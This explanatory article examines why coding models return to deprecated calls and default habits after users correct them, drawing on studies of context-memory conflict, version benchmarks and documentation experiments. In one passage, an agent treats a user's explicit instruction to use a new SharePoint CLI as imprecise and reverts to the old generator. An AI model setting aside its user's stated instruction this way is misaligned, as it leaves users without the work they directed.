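# Why coding models return to trained habits after being corrected

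## What it means for a trained habit to override a correction

Coding models are large language models that write and edit software, either by completing lines in an editor or by working through a whole project as agents. They learn from existing code, much of which follows conventions that library maintainers or the user have since dropped. Users correct them with instructions such as "stop calling this function," "use that library," or "leave out the comments." The model often keeps following the correction, but sometimes it does so once and then returns to the old pattern, even though the correction is still in its input.

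NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, offers a simple case. Its function `numpy.trapz` estimated the area under a curve. NumPy deprecated the function in August 2023, which means that the maintainers marked it for removal, and dropped it altogether in version 2.4.0. Its replacement, `numpy.trapezoid`, does the same job. Imagine a user on version 2.4.0 who tells a coding agent that `np.trapz` no longer exists and that it should call `np.trapezoid`. The agent then writes two files:

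```python
# energy.py
import numpy as np

def total_energy(power, t):
    return np.trapezoid(power, t)


# summary.py
import numpy as np

def mean_power(power, t):
    return np.trapz(power, t) / (t[-1] - t[0])
```

The first file runs, but the second crashes as soon as anything calls `mean_power`. The second file is a *reversion* because the model wrote the old pattern while the user's correction was still in its context, a few hundred lines up. If the agent software had deleted or summarised the correction to save space, the model would have had nothing to follow, which is a different fault with different remedies.

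### How weights and context settle each choice

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again.

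That computation depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on its *context*, the text it reads when it answers, including instructions, project files, documentation, tool output and its own earlier replies. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it has stored in its weights and can produce without anyone supplying it. An *in-context correction* is a statement in the context that a pattern is wrong or unwanted, with or without a replacement. It may come from the user in conversation or from an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads in every session. Neither kind of correction changes the weights, so the trained tendency to write `np.trapz` is as strong after the user's correction as before, and the correction has to outweigh it again at every call.

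The point at which the model chooses between the old call and the new one depends on the code. If the model's vocabulary splits both NumPy names after `trap`, the right and wrong calls are identical up to that point, and the next token determines which one the model writes. In the data-table library pandas, the old way to add rows was `df = df.append(new_rows)`, and the current way is `df = pd.concat([df, new_rows])`. These diverge just after the equals sign, so a model that has already written `df = df.` has little chance left of producing the current version.

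Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how much the surrounding code alone affects whether a model writes a deprecated call or its replacement. They collected functions from open-source Python projects, cut each one off just before one of these calls, and had seven models write the next line. The prompts contained no correction. For the six open models, they also added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each call, and on average the call that the code had originally used was more likely. Among completions that used either call, the deprecated one made up roughly 70 to 90% in code that had originally used it and 9 to 18% in code that had used the replacement, although each model's weights were the same in both cases. These models are small and old by now, but current ones still choose between two calls based on both their weights and the context.

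When a model samples its output at random, the same context can produce different code. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows five completions of a single piece of code that checks whether an object is near its goal. One used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement `torch.linalg.norm`, and three did the check some other way, for instance with `torch.isclose`. Nobody had corrected the model in this example, but with that much variation, a model can follow a correction in one file and revert in the next even though nothing of substance has changed.

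The probability that a model gives to a piece of code before the correction comes into play is its *prior*. A little arithmetic shows why a strong prior is a problem even for a correction that works well:

odds of old call with the correction = odds of old call without it × effect of the correction

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that without any correction the model would write `np.trapz` fifty times for every `np.trapezoid`. A correction that cuts those odds by a factor of 500 brings them to 1 to 10, which leaves about a 9% chance of the old call each time. Over twelve independent calls, the chance of at least one reversion is 1 − (10/11)¹², or about 68%. Real calls are not independent, since each compliant one joins the context and probably makes the next more likely to comply. Under greedy decoding, the model would never choose a 9% option unless the surrounding code made it more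 likely than the alternative. But a user who sees one reversion in a long session cannot conclude that the model ignored the correction, because a correction can have a large effect and still not prevent every reversion.

### The formal set-up of a conflict

When the context contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, researchers speak of a *context-memory conflict*. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, give a formal version that works for code. They split a prompt into a context *c* and a query *q*, write *M* for the model, and proceed as follows:

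1. Put the query to the model alone. The answer, *y*<sub>PK</sub> = *M*(*q*), counts as its parametric knowledge on that query.
2. Find the functions and operators in that answer and fill in a template to build a contradicting context *c′*, for example a statement that one of those functions no longer exists.
3. Put the same query again with the contradiction in front of it, which gives *y′* = *M*(*c′*, *q*).
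4. Sort *y′* as parametric, conflicting or other.

The labels take some getting used to. "Conflicting" means that the answer agrees with the contradicting context, so in ordinary terms the model obeyed. "Parametric" means that it stuck to its old answer, which is a reversion. When the correction names a replacement, as in the NumPy case, the sorting comes out like this:

| Calls in the new code | Label |
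|---|---|
| `np.trapezoid` only | conflicting |
| `np.trapz` only | parametric |
| both | other (with a subgroup of its own) |
| neither | other |

When the correction names no replacement, only the removed function counts: code that contains it is parametric and code that avoids it is conflicting.

None of this measures whether the code is right. A file that tries `np.trapezoid` and falls back on `np.trapz` for older installations is counted as "other", though it may be sensible. Code that uses the SciPy library for integration is also counted as "other", though NumPy's maintainers recommend SciPy as an alternative in the same release notes. The "other" category can also be large. Between 77 and 91% of the next-line completions that Wang and colleagues collected used neither the deprecated call nor its replacement. Any reversion rate therefore depends on whether the denominator includes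 such answers.

Step 1 also has a problem, because it treats a single answer as what the model has stored. If answers vary as much as Liu and colleagues show, one random sample could be the old call, the new call or neither, and whichever it was would be recorded as the model's knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, use a stricter rule for factual questions, accepting something as a model's belief only if the model gives the same answer to every rewording of the question and rejects the alternatives. The equivalent for code would be to sample several completions per task and keep only the tasks where most of them use the old call. The set-up also consists of only one correction followed by one answer, while the agent in the NumPy case had already complied once.

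The idea itself predates coding agents. It began in question answering, with Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took passages that contained the answer to a question and swapped the answer for something else, so that a passage about the First World War now had the United States declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Then they asked whom the United States had fought. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the true passage, and counted how often it now gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. Their memorization ratio is the share of original answers among originals and substitutes:

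*M*<sub>R</sub> = *p*<sub>original</sub> / (*p*<sub>original</sub> + *p*<sub>substitute</sub>)

Wang and colleagues' figures for deprecated calls have the same form. A version of the language model T5 trained on one set of questions went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. This share rose with model size and fell to almost zero when the researchers added altered passages to the training data. These results come from older models, which were small and had each been trained for that one task.

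Better models still have this conflict, though. Sun and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to ignore its own beliefs and answer only from a given passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted those beliefs in an implausible way than when it agreed with them. When the model instead had to answer from its own knowledge and disregard the passage, a plausible contradicting passage cut accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. Either the weights or the context can therefore interfere when the task calls for the other, so the weights are not simply stronger than the context.

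### Stale knowledge and preference

A model can write the same wrong line of code for two different reasons. One is that the library changed after the model's training data ended, so the model has never seen the change. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, call the model's parametric knowledge stale in this case. To isolate such cases, they used only changes from library versions released after December 2023, later than the training data of most widely used models at the time. The correction is then the model's only source of information about the change. Its old call is *anachronistic*, meaning correct for some version of the library but not for the one in use.

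In the other case, the model has learned both calls but has a preference for one, meaning only that it can produce the alternative but gives it a lower probability. Documentation should help much more with stale knowledge, where it supplies missing information, than with a preference, where the model already has that information. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask the model, in a fresh session without the correction, what has replaced the function. If it answers correctly, the problem is not simply a lack of knowledge.

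Release dates can also help distinguish a habit from missing knowledge. pandas deprecated `DataFrame.append` in version 1.4.0, and the removal is listed in *What's new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* (2023). A model whose training data runs into 2025 has had two years of code written with `concat` to learn from, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for its use of `append`. The NumPy case is less clear because such a model has very likely seen both names but may not have learned that version 2.4.0 removed the old one. In that case, its knowledge of whether the old call still runs is out of date, and it also has a preference about which name to write.

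A model that has learned both patterns from contradictory training data also has a conflict within its weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) distinguishes this intra-memory conflict from context-memory conflict, partly because added context gives some control over context-memory conflict. Both can be present in a corrected coding session, where the weights encode both patterns and the correction specifies one of them.

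One way to expose a preference for an old call is to pick tasks where both it and its replacement still run. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) does this with tasks that carry explicit deprecation alerts, and scores each first attempt twice. The lenient score accepts either call, while the strict score accepts only the current one. With one of the compared methods, labelled Memory, 74.39% of attempts passed leniently and the strict pass rate was 29.27 points lower, so about two in five of the working solutions relied on a deprecated call. Many of these solutions probably do reflect a preference, but the model may not have been able to produce the newer call in every case, and the test would be stronger if it checked that first.

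The two histories also seem to affect the weights differently. When Liu and colleagues retrained three small code models to stop producing deprecated calls, calls deprecated after a model's training data ended were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated before. Perhaps the model had not learned an established alternative to use instead.

Using deprecated APIs is one of four habits that users try to correct. (An API is the set of functions, parameters and classes through which a program uses a library.) The second is continuing to import a preferred library after the user has asked for a different one. The third is using a default style, such as putting a comment on every line or a catch-all error handler around every function. The fourth is writing mocked tests, in which a stand-in object, called a *mock*, replaces a real component such as a database, so the test can pass without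 using the real one.

Stale knowledge is a plausible explanation only for the deprecated APIs. With the other three habits, usually no fact has changed. Mocks, for example, are still valid Python, but the user does not want them here. "Context-memory conflict" describes these cases slightly loosely, but Bae and colleagues' procedure still applies, because it needs only the model's default answer and a statement against it. The practical obstacle is sorting the model's answers. A program can search a file for `np.trapz`, but deciding whether a test mocks too much takes judgement.

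A reversion could have any of four causes, and more than one may apply to the same line of code. The old pattern may be so common in the training data that the model's prior for it outweighs the correction. The correction may give too little information, for instance if it rules out a function call without making clear what should replace it or where the rule applies. Post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on human preferences and on rewards such as passing tests, may have taught the model to prefer certain libraries, styles and kinds of test. Finally, other text in the context, including neighbouring files and the model's own earlier code, may favour the old pattern and cancel out much of the correction's effect.

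## First explanation: the old pattern dominates the training data

When a library's maintainers replace a function, the old one has usually been spreading for years through repositories, tutorials and forum answers, most of which stay online. A model's training data will therefore contain far more examples of the old call than of the new one. According to the first explanation, this imbalance is the main reason models revert to the old call after being corrected. The old call starts out so much more likely than the new one that a correction can greatly reduce its odds and still leave it more likely.

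Waldek Mastykarz, a developer advocate, calls this "training data gravity" in *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs*, a June 2026 Microsoft blog post about command-line tools (CLIs) and software development kits (SDKs). Mastykarz writes that an agent that picks a retired tool is doing "exactly what ten years of training data told it to do". The replacement may have only six months of material, perhaps a few announcements and some updated documentation. Mastykarz thinks a model's confidence in a tool grows with the amount of training data about it, however old that data is.

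The main case in the post is the SharePoint Framework (SPFx), which developers use to extend Microsoft's SharePoint sites. For years they have created new projects with a generator that runs on the tool Yeoman. The SPFx team was preparing a new CLI to replace the generator and wanted to know whether agents would use it. When tested, the agent ignored the new CLI and put together the old Yeoman command from memory. Even when the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, it treated their wording as imprecise and went back to the generator. In one evaluation, the agent considered in its reasoning text that a standalone CLI might have come out, but chose the established tool as the standard approach. Mastykarz regards this as a rational inference from outdated data.

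This practitioner's account gives no model name, number of runs or count of training examples, so the link to data volume is Mastykarz's inference. The correction may also have failed because "SPFx CLI" could just as well describe the old generator. Mastykarz warns that models tend to merge a tool with a descriptive name into its predecessor, while a distinctive name such as Vite prevents this. The agent may therefore have taken the correction as a request for the old tool and followed it. A high prior for the old tool would still matter, because it would make that reading more likely, but a clearer correction might have been enough.

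Most research on deprecated APIs assumes that models favor them because they were trained on old code. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) attributes the bias towards deprecated calls to training on old repositories, and Liu and colleagues trace it to code written for past library versions. Old code also disappears slowly. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated API uses.

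### What a correction has to overcome

Taking logarithms turns the odds formula from the previous section into a subtraction:

log(odds of old call with the correction) = log(odds without it) − log(factor by which the correction cuts them)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would write the old call 1,000 times for every use of the new one, and that a correction cuts those odds by a factor of 500. The odds are then 2 to 1, so the model still writes the old call two times out of three. Under greedy decoding it would write the old call every time, and the user would probably conclude that the correction had done nothing.

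In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that a sum of this kind predicts real models' behaviour well in a different setting. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from an unusual persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and measured how likely its next answer was to fit the persona. That probability rose slowly, then quickly around 50%, then levelled off. A statistical model built on log-odds predicted the probabilities in held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98.

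The rise is sudden because a probability changes fastest around even odds. In the invented example, making the correction four times stronger would move the odds from 2 to 1 in favour of the old call to 2 to 1 against it, cutting the chance of the old call from 67% to 33%. A correction that only reduced the original odds of 1,000 to 1 by a factor of four would leave them at 250 to 1, and the chance of the old call would stay above 99%. So one wording of a correction can seem useless while a slightly stronger one seems to work. However, persona questions are very different from coding tasks, and Bigelow and colleagues used repeated examples, whereas a user typically gives one instruction.

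Small risks also add up over a long session, as the previous section showed. At a 2% chance of reversion per call (another invented number), the chance of at least one reversion in 50 independent calls is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the prior odds favor the old pattern by 1,000 to 1, a correction would have to shift them by a factor of 49,000 to bring the chance per call down to 2%, and by a factor of nearly a million to keep the chance of any reversion in 50 calls below 5%.

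This explanation depends on whether frequency in the training data determines how high the prior is. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) examined this for facts about people, places and other entities in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. They used the Pythia models, whose training corpus is public, so they could count how often each name appeared. For each entity, they calculated a susceptibility score, which measures how far statements in the context shift the model's answers about it on average. In the one model they examined closely, entities that appeared more often in the training data had lower scores, as the frequency view predicts.

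The pattern is less reliable in a wider set of models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false capital for each of 218 countries, such as London for Poland, and then asked them for the capital. Seventeen models gave the true capital more often for countries that people write about a lot. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such effect, and neither did Qwen3-14B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts so firmly that frequency stops making a difference. They also allow that their frequency measure, which comes from general web, news and Wikipedia text, may not match what these models were trained on. If the first reading is right and carries over to code, ten years of tutorials would not give a current model a much higher prior than three years of them. The relative frequency of the old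 and new calls could still matter, though, because a code model has usually seen both, whereas a country has only one capital.

### Deprecated calls in code completion

Wang and colleagues' 2024 study of code completion allows a rough check of this. They went through the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries and paired 145 deprecated calls with their replacements. A code search then found 9,022 functions that used one of the deprecated calls and 19,103 that used a replacement. They used these functions to prompt seven models, ranging from CodeGen-350m to GPT-3.5. As described in the previous section, the models mostly continued in the style of the surrounding function, whether outdated or up to date.

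Wang and colleagues give two causes to explain why models use deprecated calls. The training data come from public repositories and include deprecated calls that nobody has filtered out, and the model has no information about the deprecation when it writes the code. An in-context correction supplies that information, so if the model still reverts, only the first of their causes can explain it.

The counts do not obviously support it, because the replacements were about twice as common as the deprecated calls. Search results from 2024 are only a proxy for the training data, and the older models probably learned from a larger share of old code. Still, someone who went by the totals alone would expect the new calls to have the higher prior. The figures for individual libraries are more informative:

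| Library | Functions with a deprecated call | Functions with a replacement | Deprecated share of functions | Deprecated share of completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 245 | 1,458 | 14% | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 567 | 2,988 | 16% | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 1,491 | 4,830 | 24% | under 25% |
| seaborn | 904 | 1,329 | 40% | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 4,726 | 6,406 | 42% | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 985 | 1,197 | 45% | under 20% |
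| pandas | 69 | 69 | 50% | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 100 | 63 | 61% | 40–100% |

The last column gives the approximate range across the seven models, excluding completions that used neither call. In six of the eight libraries, the models' use of deprecated calls roughly matches how common those calls were in the collected code. The study's design produces some of this match, because the prompts came from the same functions, so a library with more outdated functions also had more prompts that invited a deprecated call. SciPy and scikit-learn do not fit the pattern at all. SciPy has only four pairs of calls, so one or two unusual pairs could account for its result, but this is less likely for scikit-learn, which has 18.

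Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between libraries partly to how closely a replacement resembles the old call. In version 1.9.0, PyTorch moved many of its linear algebra functions from `torch` to `torch.linalg` without changing how programmers use them. The code before a call to `torch.lstsq` looks just like the code before a call to `torch.linalg.lstsq`, so the context gives a model little help in choosing between them, and how often each call appeared in the training data probably matters more.

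### LibEvoBench

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested thirteen much newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on whether they can keep different versions of a library apart. Many projects stay on old versions for years, so the right answer may be the old call or the new one. The benchmark covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy and has about 124,000 test items in three tasks:

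- **API calling:** The model fills in a missing call in real code from a public repository that specifies its library version.
- **API identification:** The model reads a description of a function, with the name removed, and has to supply the name.
- **Signature recall:** The model gets a function's full name and a library version and has to list the parameters from memory.

API calling has four levels of prompt. L0 contains only the code. L1 adds a description of the missing function but not its name. L2 also includes a comment stating the library version. L3 gives the function's name and the version, so only the parameters are missing.

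Cipollone and colleagues then split each library's API into two groups. Stable APIs have the same signature in every version covered, while evolving ones are those that the maintainers added, removed or changed along the way. Between 33 and 71% were evolving, depending on the library. For each version *v*, the model gets a score *S*<sub>v</sub> on the stable APIs and *E*<sub>v</sub> on the evolving ones, which the researchers combine in a harmonic mean:

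*B*<sub>v</sub> = 2*S*<sub>v</sub>*E*<sub>v</sub> / (*S*<sub>v</sub> + *E*<sub>v</sub>)

This is high only if both scores are high. The Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS) is then the average, over all pairs of library and task, of

mean(*B*<sub>v</sub>) − 0.5 × SD(*E*<sub>v</sub>) − 0.5 × *A*

where SD(*E*<sub>v</sub>) is the standard deviation of the evolving score across versions and *A* is the rate of anachronistic answers on evolving APIs. The second term lowers the score of a model that is good on some versions and poor on others, and the third does the same for one that mixes versions up.

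| Model | Stable | Evolving | Gap | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

The results behind these averages vary a lot. When GPT-5.5 filled in calls in real PyTorch code at L1, it did almost as well on evolving APIs (89.0%) as on stable ones (90.4%). When it had to list the parameters of SciPy functions from memory, it scored 99.0 on stable APIs and 80.1 on evolving ones.

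Scores on stable APIs stayed flat from the oldest library version to the newest, while scores on evolving APIs fell. The gap widened towards the newest releases even for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose training cutoffs are later than every version in the benchmark. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the important factor is how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training, rather than the cutoff date. This is probably the best evidence for the frequency explanation in recent models, but it is indirect because they did not compare the scores with the number of training examples for each version.

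The version comment at L2 is the closest thing to a correction in this benchmark, and it made almost no difference. On evolving PyTorch APIs, adding it changed accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Sonnet 4.6. The function description at L1 had raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points across models. A version number rules out some calls without listing them, so it can only help a model that has learned which calls go with which version.

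On evolving APIs, at most 2.5% of the models' answers were anachronistic, meaning that they used a function from another version of the library. If old calls had the strong hold that "gravity" suggests, this share should have been higher. When the models were wrong, they more often chose a different function that existed in the requested version, or made one up. Cipollone and colleagues think that models fall back on common functions that work in nearly every version, so the code runs and nothing reveals the gap in the model's knowledge. The count of anachronistic answers would miss some reversions of the `np.trapz` kind, however, because a deprecated function still counts as existing for as long as the library documents it.

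The results for parameters were different. When models recalled signatures, generally 6–14% of the parameters they listed were anachronistic, with about 4–7% for the three strongest models. At L3, where models wrote an actual call, the share was below 3%, perhaps because they included only the parameters they were most confident about.

Cipollone and colleagues ran the main tests without tools or a thinking budget, so the models had to answer straight away. When they repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning switched on for three models, scores improved, but the gap still grew with newer PyTorch releases. For GPT-5.1, it grew from 7.5 points on the oldest version to 24.8 on the newest without reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with it. They also gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 API-calling items, but it never used it.

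LibEvoBench's main limitation as evidence about reversion is that nobody ever corrects the model. The benchmark measures how well a model's weights separate one version from another. That separation affects the prior a correction has to overcome, but a model with a low score might still follow a clear instruction every time.

Two earlier benchmarks had similar results. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) set 328 version-specific problems across 26 libraries. The strongest models of the time solved 48–51% of them, even though most of the versions fell within the models' training periods. *VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 300 libraries and found that accuracy dropped for more recent releases. It also found that stating the version made little difference; in one test, GPT-4o scored 71.15% with the version and 71.01% without it.

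### What frequency does not explain

Wang and colleagues did test one actual correction. They took cases where a model had written a deprecated call in an up-to-date function, and inserted a comment telling it to use the replacement. The smallest model, CodeGen-350m, then used the replacement in only 25.7% of cases, but CodeLlama-7b did so in 95.5% and GPT-3.5 in 97.2%. The models were using greedy decoding, so in each of these cases the old call had been the model's first choice and a short comment was enough to change it. A high prior may be why some corrections fail, but most of the priors in this test were evidently not high enough to withstand a clear one. (The comment named the replacement. Experiments that supply documentation of a change, such as those by Ashik and colleagues, belong with the second explanation.)

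Frequency in the training data is a natural explanation for why models use deprecated calls and popular libraries. It is much less convincing for their habit of commenting every line or putting an error handler around every function, because most human programmers do not write code that way, and the training data presumably reflect this.

The hardest case for this explanation is a model that complies and then reverts, as in the NumPy example. The weights and the correction were the same for both files, so the frequency of each call in the training data cannot explain why the model complied in one and reverted in the other.

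Under the frequency view, a reversion right after a compliant call could be due to chance, since random sampling with a 2% risk per call will sometimes produce one. Reversions should then be scattered evenly through a session, or become rarer as correct calls accumulate in the context. If they cluster in certain files or become more common as the session goes on, chance is not enough to explain them. Chance also can't explain the model's choice under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

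A better defence is that the model has learned how likely `np.trapz` is after a particular stretch of code, rather than one fixed prior for the call. The second file may look more like the code in which `np.trapz` used to appear. That would fit Wang and colleagues' results, where the same weights produced very different rates of deprecated calls depending on the surrounding function. But then the training data explain only why the model has the habit, not why it returned in that particular file, which depends on the context.

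## Second explanation: the correction says too little

The second explanation is that models follow their context when it is specific and complete, and that many reversions happen because the correction leaves too much out. In Wang and colleagues' test, a one-line comment naming the replacement changed CodeLlama-7b's choice almost every time. If so little text can override the training data, the weights may not be the main reason corrections fail.

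Compare two ways of correcting the NumPy call:

```
Thin:  Don't use np.trapz.

Full:  NumPy 2.4.0 removed np.trapz. In every file of this project,
       call np.trapezoid instead, with the same arguments:
       area = np.trapezoid(y, x)
```

A correction that bans the old call without naming a replacement leaves the model to work out what to call instead, whether the arguments change and which files the ban covers. It can also leave the old call as the most likely choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives the old call a probability of 90% and four alternatives 2.5% each. A correction that cuts the odds of the old call by a factor of 20 lowers its probability to 31% and raises each alternative to about 17%. If the model simply picks the most likely call, it still picks the old one. If the correction had named one of the four alternatives, that call would have received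 most of the remaining 69%, and the model would have picked it.

The user in the NumPy example named the replacement, so an incomplete correction can explain that reversion only if the model took the instruction to apply to the first file alone.

### Evidence that models accept

This view comes from research on question answering. Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name and found that some models kept giving the original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, later suspected that the passages caused this. In one passage they altered the same way, London became the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., which is the answer the rest of the passage suggested.

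Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a new, coherent passage supporting each false answer. Eight models then chose between their own earlier answer, the false one and "uncertain". In one test on a set of factual questions, the context contained two such passages and nothing to support the earlier answer. Excluding "uncertain" responses, GPT-4 kept its earlier answer in 8.9% of cases and ChatGPT in 3.7%. The researchers also read 50 cases where a model kept its earlier answer despite a generated passage. Most involved either common sense that is hard to override or a passage that did not contradict the earlier answer directly enough. Such a passage is similar to a coding correction that says too little.

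The models kept their earlier answers much more often when the context also contained a passage supporting them. With one passage for its answer and one against, GPT-4 kept the answer 65.4% of the time, and with one for and two against, it still did so 50.3% of the time. So a good correction may be enough when nothing else in the context disagrees with it, which is rarely the case in a large codebase (see the fourth explanation). These were also 2023 models answering multiple-choice questions, with an instruction to rely on the evidence provided.

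### A test with 270 library changes

Ashik and colleagues ran a similar comparison for code. They collected 270 changes from the release notes of Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. They then asked eleven models to write a short, self-contained program showing how to use each updated function. One version of the prompt only described the change briefly, and the other also included the function's official documentation, with its signature, parameters and usage notes.

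They scored the programs in two steps:

adoption rate = programs that adopt the change at least partly / all programs

executable rate = programs that run / programs that adopt the change at least partly

For a deprecated function, any use of the recommended replacement counts as adoption, even with the wrong arguments. For a modified function, the code has to reflect at least part of the change. GPT-5 mini judged adoption and agreed with human labels on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs. To measure the executable rate, the researchers excluded programs that ignored the change, because those might run without errors while using something else. They ran the rest in the library version that had introduced the change.

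On average, documentation raised adoption from 74.64% to 92.87% and the executable rate from 42.55% to 66.36%. Since the second rate covers only programs that passed the first test, the share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran was lower, at roughly a third with the description alone and about 60% with documentation. Averaging the eleven models' results for each kind of change gives this picture:

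| Change | Adoption, description only | Adoption, with documentation | Executable, description only | Executable, with documentation | Executable, with documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function | 59% | 95% | 46% | 77% | 79% |
| Modified function | 77% | 87% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| New function | 88% | 97% | 38% | 64% | 75% |

The first row is closest to the corrections that users give. Even the brief descriptions could be fairly informative. For example, one gave both the removal of `scipy.histogram` from SciPy's main namespace and the recommended replacement, `numpy.histogram`. Yet with descriptions alone, the models used the replacements in only 59% of programs on average, and CodeLlama-13B did so in 16%. With documentation, the average was 95%.

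This is strong evidence that a fuller correction works better, but missing information may not be the whole reason. Documentation for a replacement also repeats its name, often in sample calls, and repetition alone could make the model more likely to write the new call. The correction's position seems to matter too. CodeLlama-7B's instruction-tuned version adopted the replacement in 20% of cases from the description alone. Wang and colleagues got 95.5% from the same model family with a single comment, but that comment was inside a function that was already up to date, and the model only had to write the next line.

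### Why changed parameters are harder than replaced functions

When the models had documentation, modified functions had the lowest adoption and executable rates. A deprecated function usually has a replacement with a different name, which the model can copy from the prompt. Once it has written the new name, it is less likely to return to the old usage. A modified function often keeps its name, so after the model writes the name and an opening bracket, what it has learned about that function favours the old arguments. Ashik and colleagues similarly suggest that small changes to a known call conflict more strongly with what the model has learned. Part of the gap in adoption may come from the scoring, because a correct program that doesn't need the changed parameter can still be scored as not adopting the change.

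Giving models more text did not always help. With the documentation, GPT-4o mini's executable rate on modified functions fell from 78% to 70%, and CodeLlama-13B's fell from 42% to 14%.

*NovelAPIBench* helps to separate the parts of a good correction. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, looked for library functions that a model could not use unaided, and kept only tasks that it had failed three times in a row. They then gave the model different pieces of information about the function. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, the results on 1,670 tasks were:

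| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and signature | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and signature | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

A description of the function's behaviour was almost useless by itself, probably because it didn't show the model what to type. Examples helped most. Adding the signature to the examples made hardly any difference for newly introduced functions (68.5% to 69.1%), but it raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions whose signature had changed. The five other models showed the same difference between new and changed functions. An example can be valid under both the old and the new rules, and then it doesn't show what has changed.

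This suggests that users should include a line of working code in a correction, and also give the new signature when a parameter has changed. However, Liu, Peng and colleagues selected functions that the model could not use without help, so their tasks measure missing knowledge and provide little evidence about a model that knows both calls and prefers one.

### Asking the model to check its own code

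Ashik and colleagues also tried two additions to the prompt with documentation. The first was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason about the change before writing any code. The second, on top of that, was self-reflection, which asks it to review its program afterwards. The checklist for deprecated functions had four points:

1. The old function does not appear in the code.
2. The replacement does, with all its required parameters.
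3. There are no invented or unsupported arguments.
4. The program is valid Python and will run.

If any check failed, the model was to write the program again and repeat the checks, then output only the final version.

Reasoning first raised the average executable rate only from 66% to 68%. Adding the checklist brought it to 74%. Almost all of the gain came from modified and new functions, while the rate for deprecated ones rose only from 77% to 79%. CodeLlama-13B's rate on modified functions, which had been 14% with the documentation, rose to 64%.

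The self-check hardly changed adoption, which documentation had already raised above 90%, so it seems to help mainly with using the right function correctly. Ashik and colleagues think it works because checking a finished program against a specification is easier than getting everything right while writing it. But the checklist may simply have been a better correction. It repeated the ban on the old function and added explicit rules about parameters, and the model read those rules before writing its first version. A fair test would give another group of models the same rules without asking them to check anything.

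### How often the models returned to the old call

Even with documentation, reasoning and the self-check, 195 programs did not adopt the change at all. Ashik and colleagues classified 42.1% of these as "omission", the largest group, where the model ignored what the prompt required. Only 16.4% were "old API usage", meaning that the program used the deprecated function and not its replacement, and another 12.3% mixed old and new calls. These last two groups make up 28.7% of the programs, but most should contain the old call if trained habits were the main obstacle.

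16.4% of 195 is 32 programs, about 1% of the 2,970. For deprecated functions, 3 of the 495 programs failed to adopt the replacement, and two of those contained both the deprecated call and its replacement. On this evidence, a clear and complete correction prevents nearly all reversions to a deprecated function, at least in the first program the model writes after reading the correction.

The "omission" label also covers some habits. When the prompt specified NumPy's new function `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` instead and used `unique_values` as a variable name. This was not an "old API" failure, because `np.unique` is not deprecated, but the model still used the call it had learned. Most omissions involved modified functions, where the model typically used the right name but left out the new parameters. There too, a learned pattern may have overridden the prompt,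 or the model may just have missed a detail in a long prompt, and the labels can't distinguish these causes.

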